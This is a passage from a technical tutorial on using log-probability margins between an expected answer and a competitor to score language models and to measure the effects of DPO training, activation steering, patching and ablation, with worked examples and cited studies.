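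The correction always helped when the prompt left out the options, but it usually hurt FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, the two strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend it for models trained only to predict text, with only the question in the prompt. For models trained to follow instructions, they recommend lettered options and no correction. All six models are several years old, so these recommendations are better treated as a reason to test both methods than as a rule for current models.

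### Pooling the wordings

When the tester can list the main wordings of an answer, it is more direct to combine them. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, did this for models that have to follow a written procedure while reading a text that partly contradicts it. In one example, the procedure requires vegan cooking and the text is a classic tiramisu recipe with eggs and mascarpone. The margin compares a set of answers that obey the procedure with a set that follows the text instead. The score of a set Y is the logarithm of the average probability of its wordings:

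s(Y | x) = log[ (1/|Y|) Σ exp S(y | x) ]

where |Y| is the number of wordings and the sum runs over every wording y in Y. The formula turns each log-probability back into a probability, averages these, and takes the logarithm again. Averaging the log-probabilities directly would be a mistake, because one very improbable wording could then drag down the whole set.

The invented model described earlier gave "Football" a probability of 0.60, "Futbol" 0.20 and "Tennis" 0.02. The two football wordings average 0.40, so the pooled margin is ln(0.40/0.02) = 3.00. The intervention changed their probabilities to 0.38 and 0.42, which made the unpooled margin negative, but their average is still 0.40 and the pooled margin is still 3.00.

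One could also add the probabilities without dividing by their number, which would give a margin of ln(0.80/0.02) = 3.69, ln 2 higher than with averaging. The sum measures how likely the model is to give the answer in any listed wording, but it favours the side with more wordings. Averaging instead penalises a side for listing wordings the model rarely uses. If the tester adds a third spelling that the model almost never uses, the average falls by a third and the margin drops by about 0.41, although the model has not changed. The two versions differ only by a constant that depends on the lengths of the lists, so they agree exactly on how much a margin changes between two conditions, as long as the lists stay the same.

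Jiang, Cao and colleagues measured such a change by subtracting the margin with a conflicting text from the margin with a helpful one. When they held the already generated words fixed, the difference was between 2.34 and 3.27 nats in four open-weight models. At the smaller figure, the odds of a valid answer were about ten times lower with the conflicting text than with the helpful one. For each model, they scored a single token, a short span or the full answer, whichever best separated the two conditions on development data. Choosing a measure this way can exaggerate the effect, but the difference was also positive in all four models when they normalised or matched the answers' lengths.

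### The same form and the same ending

Candidates need to have the same form, or the margin will partly measure how probable each form is. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model puts 90 per cent of its probability on option letters and 10 per cent on written-out answers. A competitor scored as "B" then has an advantage of ln 9, or 2.20 nats, over an expected answer scored as "Whirlpool bath" from its form alone. Differences in capital letters, articles and full stops can cause smaller distortions of the same kind.

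Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, measured whether models that read both images and text preferred the right answer for the current image or the answer they had given for an earlier one. They scored both candidates in the same form, using letters when both had valid letters and answer text otherwise. (Letters and answer text can give different margins even when used consistently, which a later section covers.) They used the mean log-probability per token to reduce the advantage of shorter answers. When comparing ways to make the models look at the image again, they also closed any reasoning section the model had left open and put "Final answer:" before every candidate. Without a shared lead-in like this, a candidate's score partly depends on whether the model was about to answer or was still in the middle of an explanation.

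The score also depends on whether it includes the end-of-sequence token, which marks the text as complete. Without this token, the score of "United States" is the probability that the answer starts with those words, which includes "United States of America". Adding the token makes the score the probability that the answer is exactly "United States".

Suppose a model is asked which North American country has the most people. It gives "United States" a probability of 0.30, then stops 40 per cent of the time and adds "of America" the other 60 per cent. It gives "Canada" 0.20, then stops 95 per cent of the time. Without the end token, the margin is ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. With it, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.19, and the margin is −0.46. The margin changes sign because the end token excludes "United States of America", which the shorter string had included, even though the model's preference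 between the countries is the same. If we add the probabilities of the two wordings, assuming that the model always stops after "of America", the expected answer has 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30 and the margin is ln(0.30/0.19) = 0.46.

Without the end token, the probability of "United States" includes that of "United States of America", so adding the two would have counted the longer wording twice. Wiegreffe and colleagues prove that the probabilities of a set of strings can't total more than one as long as no string is the beginning of another. They found at most 24 violations of this condition among 1,140 MMLU questions, mostly with numbers such as "2" and "200". Lists of rewordings probably break it more often, since a longer wording often extends a shorter one.

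The end token also changes an average by making every answer one token longer. If the model were certain to stop after either "Kuala Lumpur" or "Singapore", their sums would stay the same, but the tester would divide the sum for "Kuala Lumpur" by three instead of two and the sum for "Singapore" by two instead of one. The margin per token would fall from 0.21 to 0.01.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, add up the log-probabilities of each candidate's tokens, including the end token, with the same text before both candidates. Their prompts consist of ten question-and-answer pairs followed by a new question, and they use models without chat formatting. An answer in such a prompt is naturally followed by a new line and another question, so the end token may be quite improbable. This doesn't affect the margin if the end token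 is equally improbable after both answers, but any difference in its log-probability becomes part of the margin.

### What access does this need?

All these scores require the log-probability of a token that the tester chose, whether or not the model would have written it. This is simple with an open-weight model, because every run produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Companies that host models usually return only a short list of the most probable tokens at each position, or no probabilities at all. The limits vary between models and change over time, so a tester has to check the current documentation for the exact model. In early 2023, Wiegreffe and colleagues could still score whole answers on GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, although it rejected empty prompts, so they used a question mark as one of their neutral prompts. In 2026, Jiang, Cao and colleagues also tested hosted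 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but they judged these only on their written answers and measured margins on open-weight models.

A list of only the most probable tokens can still put a bound on the margin. Suppose a service returns the top five tokens after "The capital of Australia is", with Canberra at a probability of 0.50 and the fifth token at 0.03. If Perth is a candidate but isn't on the list, its probability is at most 0.03, so Canberra's lead over it is at least ln(0.50/0.03) = 2.81. When the expected answer is missing, the list gives only an upper limit on the margin, and the true value could be far lower. Dropping such prompts would make the average margin look too high, because the model did worst on them.

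Longer answers are even harder to score, because the list usually covers only the text that the model wrote. If the model wrote "Singapore", the list may show how probable "Kuala" was at that point, but not how probable "Lumpur" would have been after "Kuala". Researchers who alter a model's weights or activations rarely face these limits, because they can usually read all the logits too.

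## How does the margin change when the model is altered?

The margin is a difference between two log-probabilities, so a change in the margin is a difference between two changes. Write a for the expected answer, b for its competitor, and Δ for the value after an intervention minus the value before it. As long as b is the same answer both times,

Δm = Δlog p(a) − Δlog p(b)

If an intervention changes both log-probabilities by the same amount, Δm is zero. Very different changes can also produce the same Δm. Suppose a weaker model gives Canberra a probability of 0.20 and Sydney 0.10. Apart from rounding, each change in this table doubles the odds of Canberra against Sydney, so each raises the margin by ln 2, or about 0.69.

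| Change | Canberra | Sydney | All other tokens | Δlog p(Canberra) | Δlog p(Sydney) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Canberra rises | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Only Sydney falls | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Both rise | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Both fall | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.975 | −2.30 | −3.00 |

In the top row the model has become twice as likely to give the right answer. In the bottom row it has almost stopped giving either answer. Someone who reports only Δm can't tell these apart. (An intervention that multiplies all the logits by a common factor also changes the margin, which a later section covers.)

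### When both answers become less likely

The bottom row is common in preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kind of response that people like. A widely used method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected, and it minimises

loss = −log σ(β(m − m_ref))

Here m is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, m_ref is the same difference in the model before training, β is a positive constant, and σ(u) is 1/(1 + e^−u). The loss falls whenever m rises, whether because the chosen response's log-probability rises or because the rejected one's falls.

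*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls but the chosen responses become less likely. In the simplest experiment, they trained a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and the chosen and rejected responses were one token each. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Variants such as "yes" were among the tokens that gained most, so the shift did little harm. But when they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

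Razin and colleagues saw the same displacement when they trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request they sampled two responses from the model and labelled a refusal as better than compliance. The models already refused often, so for more than 70 per cent of the requests both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Most of the pairs had trained the models to prefer one refusal over another, and probability had moved from both to answers that complied. They don't think displacement is always harmful, since DPO often improves how well models follow ordinary instructions.

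Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, recorded both parts of the margin while they trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs. These are average log-probabilities of whole responses, in nats:

| Passes through the data | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

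The margin rose by 116.9 nats because the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61.1 nats while that of the rejected ones fell by 178.0. Judging by the margin column alone, training would seem to be going well, even though the chosen responses became more than 10^26 times less likely. The fall is this extreme because training made a thousand passes over 100 pairs, which is far more repetition than practical training involves.

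Why would training on a chosen response make it less likely? *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) attributes it to the overlap between the two responses' gradients. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give equations for each part. Write g_a for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's weights, which is the direction in weight space that raises it fastest, and g_b for the gradient of the rejected response's. A small DPO step on one pair moves the weights along g_a − g_b. To a first approximation, with k a positive number that depends on the step size,

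Δlog p(chosen) = k(‖g_a‖² − g_a·g_b)

Δlog p(rejected) = k(g_a·g_b − ‖g_b‖²)

Δm = k‖g_a − g_b‖²

The last expression is a square, so the margin never falls, but the chosen response becomes less likely whenever g_a·g_b is larger than ‖g_a‖². This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. With g_a = (1,0), g_b = (2,0) and k = 1, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 1 nat and the rejected response's falls by 2, so the margin rises by 1. Chen and colleagues find that the two gradients usually point in similar directions, which makes sense because both responses are fluent answers to the same prompt.

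Researchers have since proposed many remedies. Chen and colleagues rescale the two gradients during training so that the rejected response becomes less likely but the chosen one doesn't. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability collapses, and adds a penalty that, under DPO, keeps the chosen responses about as likely as before. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for training objectives that don't drive both probabilities towards zero. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that their method makes the chosen responses more likely but leaves a smaller margin. They also report that it beats DPO on downstream tests, so the model with the larger margin isn't necessarily the better one.

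These results are a good reason to report Δlog p(a) and Δlog p(b) separately, next to Δm. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, does something similar by reporting separate rewards for the chosen and rejected responses. After ordinary DPO, these were about +2 and −25, a gap of 27. In DPO the reward is normally β times the change in log-probability since training began. If the paper uses that definition, the chosen response had fallen from its peak but was still more likely than at the start, and nearly all of the gap came from the rejected response. The same gap could also occur if both responses had become much less likely.

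### Pushing the last layer

For a change to a model's final internal state, one can work out Δm exactly. Call that state h. The model computes the logit of token v as w_v·h plus a constant, where w_v is the token's output vector. (Most models rescale the state just before this step, and h here is the state after rescaling.) Let t be the target, the token an experimenter wants to promote, and r its rival. If the experimenter adds a vector δ to h, the logit of t changes by w_t·δ and that of r by w_r·δ, so

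Δm = (w_t − w_r)·δ

The normaliser changes too, but it cancels as before. The formula doesn't include h or the output vectors of other tokens, so the same push changes the logit margin by the same amount for every prompt. The combined effect of two pushes is the sum of their separate effects.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, ask which push of limited length raises the margin most. If δ has length at most ε, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

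(w_t − w_r)·δ ≤ ε‖w_t − w_r‖

with equality when δ has length ε and points along w_t − w_r. When two tokens have nearly the same output vector, a push therefore has to be long to separate them.

A push along w_t raises the target's logit fastest, but it can lower the margin by raising the rival's logit even more. If θ is the angle between w_t and w_t − w_r, a push of length ε along w_t changes the margin by ε‖w_t − w_r‖ cos θ, which is negative when θ is more than 90 degrees. For example, if w_t = (1,0), w_r = (2,0) and the push is δ = (1,0), the target's logit rises by 1 and the rival's by 2, so the margin falls by 1.

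Khorasani and colleagues compared pushes along w_t − w_r and along w_t alone in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on sentences where the verb has to agree with a singular or plural subject. They tried to change the grammatical number that the model had encoded for the subject, for instance by promoting "are" over "is" after "The key". To measure success, they trained a separate classifier to read the subject's number from the final state, and recorded the probability it gave to the intended number after the push. This probability averaged 0.94 for w_t − w_r and 0.74 for w_t alone. A second score, for leaving an unrelated property of the sentence unchanged, was 0.81 in both cases. The comparison isn't quite the one in the theorem, because the method takes repeated steps along the gradient without fixing their total length, so the two pushes probably had different lengths. The scores also measure what a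 classifier can read from the state, not how often the model changed its verb.

Pushing along w_t − w_r can raise the target's margin over the rival while lowering the target relative to other tokens. With the vectors above, the best push of length 1 is (−1,0). It lowers the target's logit by 1 and the rival's by 2, so the margin rises by 1 even though both logits fall. If another token has the output vector (−1,0), the same push raises its logit by 1, so the target's log-probability falls by 2 nats relative to that token's.

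Razin and colleagues derived a similar result for preference training with single-token responses, under the simplifying assumption that training can adjust the internal states directly. At each moment, the tokens whose log-probability rises fastest are those whose output vectors have the largest component along w_t − w_r. The subtraction removes what the two tokens have in common. "No" and "Never" are both negative answers, so the difference between their vectors may have little to do with saying no, and moving the internal state in that direction can raise the probability of "Yes".

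The exact formula holds only for the last layer. Earlier in the network, a small push changes the margin by roughly δ times the gradient of m at that layer. This estimate may be wrong for a large push because the later layers aren't linear. However, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that most effects of patching are linear and additive in logits.

### Keeping the competitor or choosing again

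Since an intervention can raise the margin over one rival and lower it over another, the experimenter needs a rule for choosing the competitor. A fixed competitor is the strongest one on the unaltered model, kept for every later comparison. A re-picked competitor is the strongest one after each intervention, whichever answer that is. In this example Melbourne overtakes Sydney:

| | Before | After | Change |
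|---|---|---|---|
| log p(Canberra) | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| log p(Sydney) | −1.2 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| log p(Melbourne) | −3.0 | −1.3 | +1.7 |
| Margin with Sydney fixed | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 |
| Margin with the competitor re-picked | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Both margins are arithmetically correct, but one suggests that the intervention helped Canberra and the other that it did some harm. Canberra's lead over Sydney grew, but another answer is now closer to Canberra than Sydney was before.

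The fixed-competitor margin is never lower than the re-picked one, because the fixed competitor is also a candidate when the strongest competitor is re-picked. The two margins are equal if the fixed competitor is still the strongest. Otherwise, they differ by the new strongest competitor's log-probability minus the fixed competitor's, which in the example is −1.3 − (−2.5) = 1.2.

The margin over a fixed competitor and the margin over a re-picked one start out equal, so fixing the competitor can make an intervention look better for the expected answer than it was, but never worse. If the fixed margin drops, the re-picked margin drops by at least as much, as Shreyas and colleagues note about their medical models. If the fixed margin rises, the re-picked margin may rise by less or even fall.

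The bias arises from choosing the competitor before the intervention. If the experimenter had instead fixed Melbourne, the strongest competitor in the altered model, the margin would have fallen by 2.0, from 2.3 to 0.3. Choosing the competitor after the intervention gives the correct margin for the altered model but can overstate the original margin, so any error makes the intervention look worse. The change measured by re-picking the competitor therefore always lies between the two fixed-competitor changes. In this example it is −0.2, and the other two are −2.0 and +1.0.

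The re-picked margin is the right measure for questions about the model's decision, because its sign shows whether the expected answer still ranks first. However, it can change direction abruptly. Suppose someone steers the model gradually from the first column of the table to the second, and all three log-probabilities change linearly. For the first 60 per cent of the way, Sydney remains the strongest competitor and the margin rises from 0.5 to 1.1. Then Melbourne overtakes Sydney, and the margin falls to 0.3 over the remaining 40 per cent. A gradient calculated at the start depends only on Canberra and Sydney, so extrapolating from it gives a final margin of 1.5 instead of 0.3.

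A margin with a fixed competitor has no such corner, so it is easier to use with methods that estimate effects from gradients. It also suits paired comparisons. If an experimenter ablates 200 components one at a time, every margin is between the same two answers, so a difference between two components can't come from a change of competitor. In work on a model's internals, it makes sense to use a fixed competitor for the main measurements and also report the re-picked margin and how often the strongest competitor changed.

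### Normalised recovery

Activation patching usually produces three margins for each prompt, and researchers often combine them into one number. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt. The last run uses the corrupted prompt again, but replaces the activation of one component with the saved one. In all three runs, m is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". The normalised recovery is

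R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

An R of 0 means the patch left the margin unchanged, and an R of 1 means it fully restored the clean margin. Suppose the margin is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and −2 after patching. Then R = 2/8 = 0.25, so patching this one component restored a quarter of the difference, although the model still answers "Rome".

R can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures R on a question about how a model has changed, with an answer that begins "I became slightly". The margin is the log-probability of "safer" minus that of "riskier", and the patch copies an activation from a donor run into a target run. A negative R means the patch moved the answer away from the donor's. The paper also swaps donor and target and averages the two results,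 so R doesn't depend on the direction of the patch.

The formula needs a fixed competitor. If the competitor were re-picked for each run, the numerator might compare Paris with London and the denominator Paris with Rome, and the ratio would have no clear meaning. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how models compare numbers, therefore keeps the same two tokens in all three runs. Even then, a patch that works perfectly doesn't always score R = 1. In that study, the token the patch should promote isn't an answer to the clean prompt, so the clean margin can be negative.

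A more serious problem arises when the clean and corrupted margins are close together. Suppose a patch raises the margin by 0.12:

| Clean margin | Corrupted margin | Patched margin | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | −4.00 | −3.88 | 0.015 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 6 |

The shift is the same in both rows, but R is 400 times larger in the second because the denominator is 0.02 instead of 8. The corruption hardly changed the margin there, so even a small shift counts as a recovery of 600 per cent. One such prompt can also dominate an average. The mean of the two R values is about 3, whereas the average shift divided by the average denominator is 0.12/4.01, or 0.03. Averaging before dividing is much more stable, although it gives more weight to prompts on which the corruption had a large effect.

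Another option is to leave out the prompts with small denominators. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) did this and kept 229 of 256 pairs in one task. The result then describes only prompts on which the corruption made a noticeable difference, so a paper should state the cutoff and how many prompts it removed. As a control, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) scrambled the tokens of a trigger that makes a model switch language. This left the clean and corrupted margins almost identical, so the paper plotted the control in plain logits instead of dividing by their difference, and the curve stayed flat.

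*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) deals with the same problem for similarity scores between texts. Its main measure is the fraction of the clean model's correctly ranked cases that the patched model still ranks correctly. This always lies between 0 and 1, but as a form of accuracy, it does not measure how much each score changed.

The denominator can also be negative, when the clean margin is lower than the corrupted one. A patch that raises the margin then gets a negative R. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a non-transformer language model, instead divides by the absolute value of the denominator, or by 1 when the denominator is zero, so a rise in the margin always gets a positive score. But when the denominator is negative, a patch that completely restores the clean margin scores −1 instead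 of 1.

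## What have patching, ablation and steering experiments found with it?

### Finding the heads behind a margin

In sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small favors the expected name (here "Mary") over the repeated one ("John") by an average margin of 3.56. Wang and colleagues tested which of the model's 144 attention heads produce that margin. For each sentence, they made a counterpart with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. They saved one head's output on the counterpart and put it into the run on the original sentence. They let the new output reach the logits only by paths that skip other attention heads, so the change in the margin measured the head's direct effect. They called this method path patching.

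Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the margin. Replacing the output of any of three "name mover" heads lowered it a lot. These heads mostly attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Replacing the output of either of two "negative name mover" heads raised the margin. These heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging reduces the model's loss when it is wrong.

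Wang and colleagues then traced the computation backwards. Four earlier heads keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name, and others detect the repetition. The resulting circuit, the set of components responsible for the behaviour, has 26 heads. When they ablated all the attention heads outside it, the margin stayed within 0.46 of its original value, so the circuit accounts for about 87 per cent of the margin.

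If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating the right name as well should make it err more often. The test added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. In the control passages, the extra sentence instead mentioned John, the wrong answer.

| Prompt | Margin | Probability of the right name | Wrong name ahead |
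|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the wrong name | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right name | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause. The prediction is good evidence for the circuit, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these prompts without knowing about the circuit.

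### Where the margin and the probability disagreed

Zhang and Nanda repeated the search for important heads on 500 of these sentences to test whether the choice of measure changes which heads the search finds. They corrupted each prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then patched the clean output of one head at a time into the corrupted run. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect over all heads.

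The margin detected both negative name movers, but the probability of "Mary" detected only one. In the corrupted run, "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The cutoff for a negative effect was −0.027, so a head had to push the probability almost to zero to be detected. The missed head scored −0.022.

Equal and opposite changes in the margin can change the probability by different amounts. Suppose one patch raises the logit of "Mary" by 1 and another lowers it by 1, with all other logits unchanged. The margin changes by 1 in both cases, but if the probability of "Mary" starts at 0.03, the first patch raises it by 0.048 and the second lowers it by only 0.019. With Zhang and Nanda's cutoffs, only the first would count as detected.

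They confirmed the explanation with corrupted prompts that used three unrelated names, on which the original answer had a probability of only 0.0005. They could no longer find either negative head using the probability, but still found both using the margin.

The two measures also disagreed about where GPT-2 XL, a larger model, retrieves facts. On 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", Zhang and Nanda patched the model's MLP layers, which process each position separately, in groups of five. They compared the total effect at the last token of the subject with the total at its middle tokens:

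| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by margin |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject in its place | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to it | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The subject's last token matters far more than its middle tokens when effects are measured by probability, but only slightly more, or even less, when they are measured by the margin. A likely reason is that a given gain in logits adds more probability once an answer is no longer very improbable, which exaggerates the strongest effects. The earlier claim that models retrieve facts mainly at the subject's last token therefore depends partly on the measure.

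Zhang and Nanda recommend the margin partly because it detects negative heads, and partly because it excludes effects that don't help the model choose between names. For example, a head that raises the logits of all names equally makes "Mary" more probable but leaves the margin between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. That head would be important to someone studying why the model produces a name at all, but the margin would not detect it.

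The choice of prompts mattered at least as much as the choice of measure. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", neither measure detected more than one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the two names in the first clause, almost every method found all three. They suggest that different corruptions trace different information, in one case where the right name stands and in the other which name it is.

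### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5 per cent, or about 0.2, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects. The fall was small because other heads compensated, which is called self-repair.

To measure it, one needs to know how much the ablated component had contributed. The model's final state is a sum of the outputs of its components, plus the starting representation of the token. If u is one component's output at the last position, its direct contribution to the margin is

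d = (w_a − w_b)·u

where w_a and w_b are the output vectors of the two answers. (This leaves out the rescaling before the last step.) Setting u to zero would lower the margin by exactly d if nothing else changed. But later components take the altered state as their input, so their outputs change too. The amount of self-repair is d minus the actual fall in the margin.

Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to a margin of 3.5. If ablating it makes later heads contribute 1.7 more than before, the margin falls by only 0.3, to 3.2. This small drop makes the head look unimportant, although it supplied more than half of the original margin.

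Wang and colleagues called the eight heads with the strongest direct effect after the ablation "backup name movers". Four of them had already behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the last two mostly copied the wrong name. They suspect that the backups come from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them, but they didn't test this.

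Self-repair also makes it hard to tell whether an account of a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Its flaw appeared only when the researchers ablated the same heads in both the smaller circuit and the full model, and the full model kept much more of its margin. The 26-head circuit passed most tests of this kind, but it still leaves some of the computation unexplained, because a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made its margin differ from the model's by up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original margin.

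Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model, and left open whether the effect occurs elsewhere. Zheng and Shi cite a later paper, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023), for the point that components of language models can compensate for one another. A small fall in the margin after a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. Path patching avoids part of the problem by measuring direct effects while holding the other heads fixed, and ablating several components together can reveal the backups.

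### What replaces the ablated output

The effect of an ablation on the margin depends on what replaces the component's output. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to the margin on one prompt, its average contribution over a reference set of prompts is 1.5, and it contributes −0.5 on another prompt from that set. If the outputs of later components don't change, replacing the head's output with zero lowers the margin by 2.0. Replacing it with the head's average output lowers the margin by 0.5, and replacing it with the head's output from the other prompt, called resampling, lowers the margin by 2.5.

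Each number measures a different effect. Zero ablation removes the head's entire contribution, including the part that is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation removes only the part specific to this prompt. Resampling substitutes the head's output from another prompt, which may favour the competitor, so the result depends on the prompt drawn and is usually averaged over many draws.

Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and preferred mean ablation. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant. They averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template, so that the mean kept information about the grammar but not about a repeated name. In their task's ordinary sentences, one name always occurs twice, so a mean over those sentences would still have contained the information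 that a name was repeated, which is part of what the circuit computes.

The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't always change the conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including the one with two names, from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They mostly used zero ablation, but reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation. Because they measured accuracy, they could have missed smaller shifts in the margin.

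Their main result is a warning that applies to ablation with any replacement value. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers usually hurt performance more than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. But with one of their two methods for finding circuits, it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. With the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits overlapped heavily, and many of their components seem to be needed for almost every task. An experiment that ablates only one circuit and tests only one task can't show how much ablating another task's circuit would hurt.

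### Undoing the effect of a distractor

Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to repeat tokens from earlier in the prompt, even irrelevant ones. For example, putting "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" before a question about China's capital lowered the lead of "Beijing" over "Tokyo" in Llama-3.1-8B. Zheng and Shi ablated heads to find those whose removal restores this lead.

For each prompt, they compared three margins:

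D = m(without distractor) − m(with distractor)

Δ = m(with distractor, after ablation) − m(with distractor)

R = Δ / D

This R is a form of normalised recovery that uses an ablation instead of a patch. The filter described earlier, which requires a D of at least 0.5, kept 1,722 of 2,280 prompts.

To choose the heads, they attached an adjustable switch to each one and used gradients to find the switches that raised the margin most, with a penalty for switching off too many. They then set the outputs of the 80 highest-ranked heads, out of 1,024, to zero. They ran this search separately on each of the 19 relations, such as country and capital, and also once on a mixture of all of them. These are averages on test prompts:

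| 80 ablated heads | Change in the margin | Recovery R |
|---|---|---|
| Found on the mixture of relations | 4.90 | 1.46 |
| Found on the tested relation | 4.72 | 1.40 |
| Chosen at random | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Chosen at random from the same layers | −1.00 | −0.32 |

The random sets show that ablating just any 80 heads doesn't raise the margin. Ablating the heads found on the mixture raised it slightly more than ablating those found on the tested relation alone, so many relations must share a good part of the mechanism. Ablating heads found on a different relation also raised the margin, and more so when that relation belonged to the same broad family, such as parts and wholes. The pattern was similar in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

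A recovery of 1.46 means that the margin ended up higher than it had been without the distractor, so the ablation must do something besides cancelling the distractor. Zheng and Shi rightly decline to read such values as percentages of a repair. They list the "clean harm" of ablating the mixture's heads, which is the harm on prompts without a distractor, as −0.99. If this is the fall in the margin in nats, the clean margin rose by about 1. On average, the distractor lowered the margin by 3.86 and the ablation raised it by 4.90, which is also about 1 more than was needed to cancel the distractor. On this reading, the ablation roughly cancelled the distractor and also raised the margin by about 1 whether or not there was a distractor.

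The cutoff for D also affects the size of R, because a small loss in the denominator inflates the ratio. The last two columns give the average recovery with heads found on other relations:

| Minimum loss D | Prompts kept | Same family | Different family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,776 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 1,722 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 1,660 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 1.00 | 1,590 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

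The recoveries fall by about a tenth as the cutoff rises, but the gap between the columns barely changes, so the comparison between families is more trustworthy than any single value of R.

Zheng and Shi also tried a milder intervention on 100 prompts. They replaced the heads' outputs with those from the prompt without the distractor, rather than with zeros. The recovery was 0.60, compared with 1.46 for zero ablation. The replacement value isn't the only possible reason for the difference, because they also replaced outputs only at the last position, rather than at all positions, and used a different sample of prompts. Doing the same to heads that the searches had rarely selected gave a recovery of only 0.07, so the main result doesn't depend on zero ablation. Replacing the mixture's heads also raised the right answer's logit and lowered the distractor's, so the gain did not come only from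 suppressing "Tokyo".

The researchers also tested whether the ablation damaged the model on other tasks. On other relation questions without distractors, the right answer was among the top three tokens 82.9 per cent of the time before ablation and 84.1 per cent after they ablated the mixture's heads. When they instead ablated the heads found only on countries and capitals, the figure fell to 72.3 per cent, and on questions about which constellation a star belongs to, it fell from 85.6 to 41.7 per cent. Ablating either set of heads had raised the margin on distracted prompts by a similar amount, so that margin alone would not have revealed the damage. Ablating the mixture's heads also reduced the share of right answers in the top ten from 66.9 to 61.0 per cent across tasks that the model has to pick up from examples in the prompt, including spelling correction, translation and arbitrary mappings.

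### What does a steering vector change?

People often build a steering vector by averaging a model's activations while it performs a task. Shih and colleagues tested whether, when adding the vector makes the model perform the task, it also recreates the state in which the model normally does so. They studied Qwen2.5-7B changing verbs from present to past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translating English words into Spanish.

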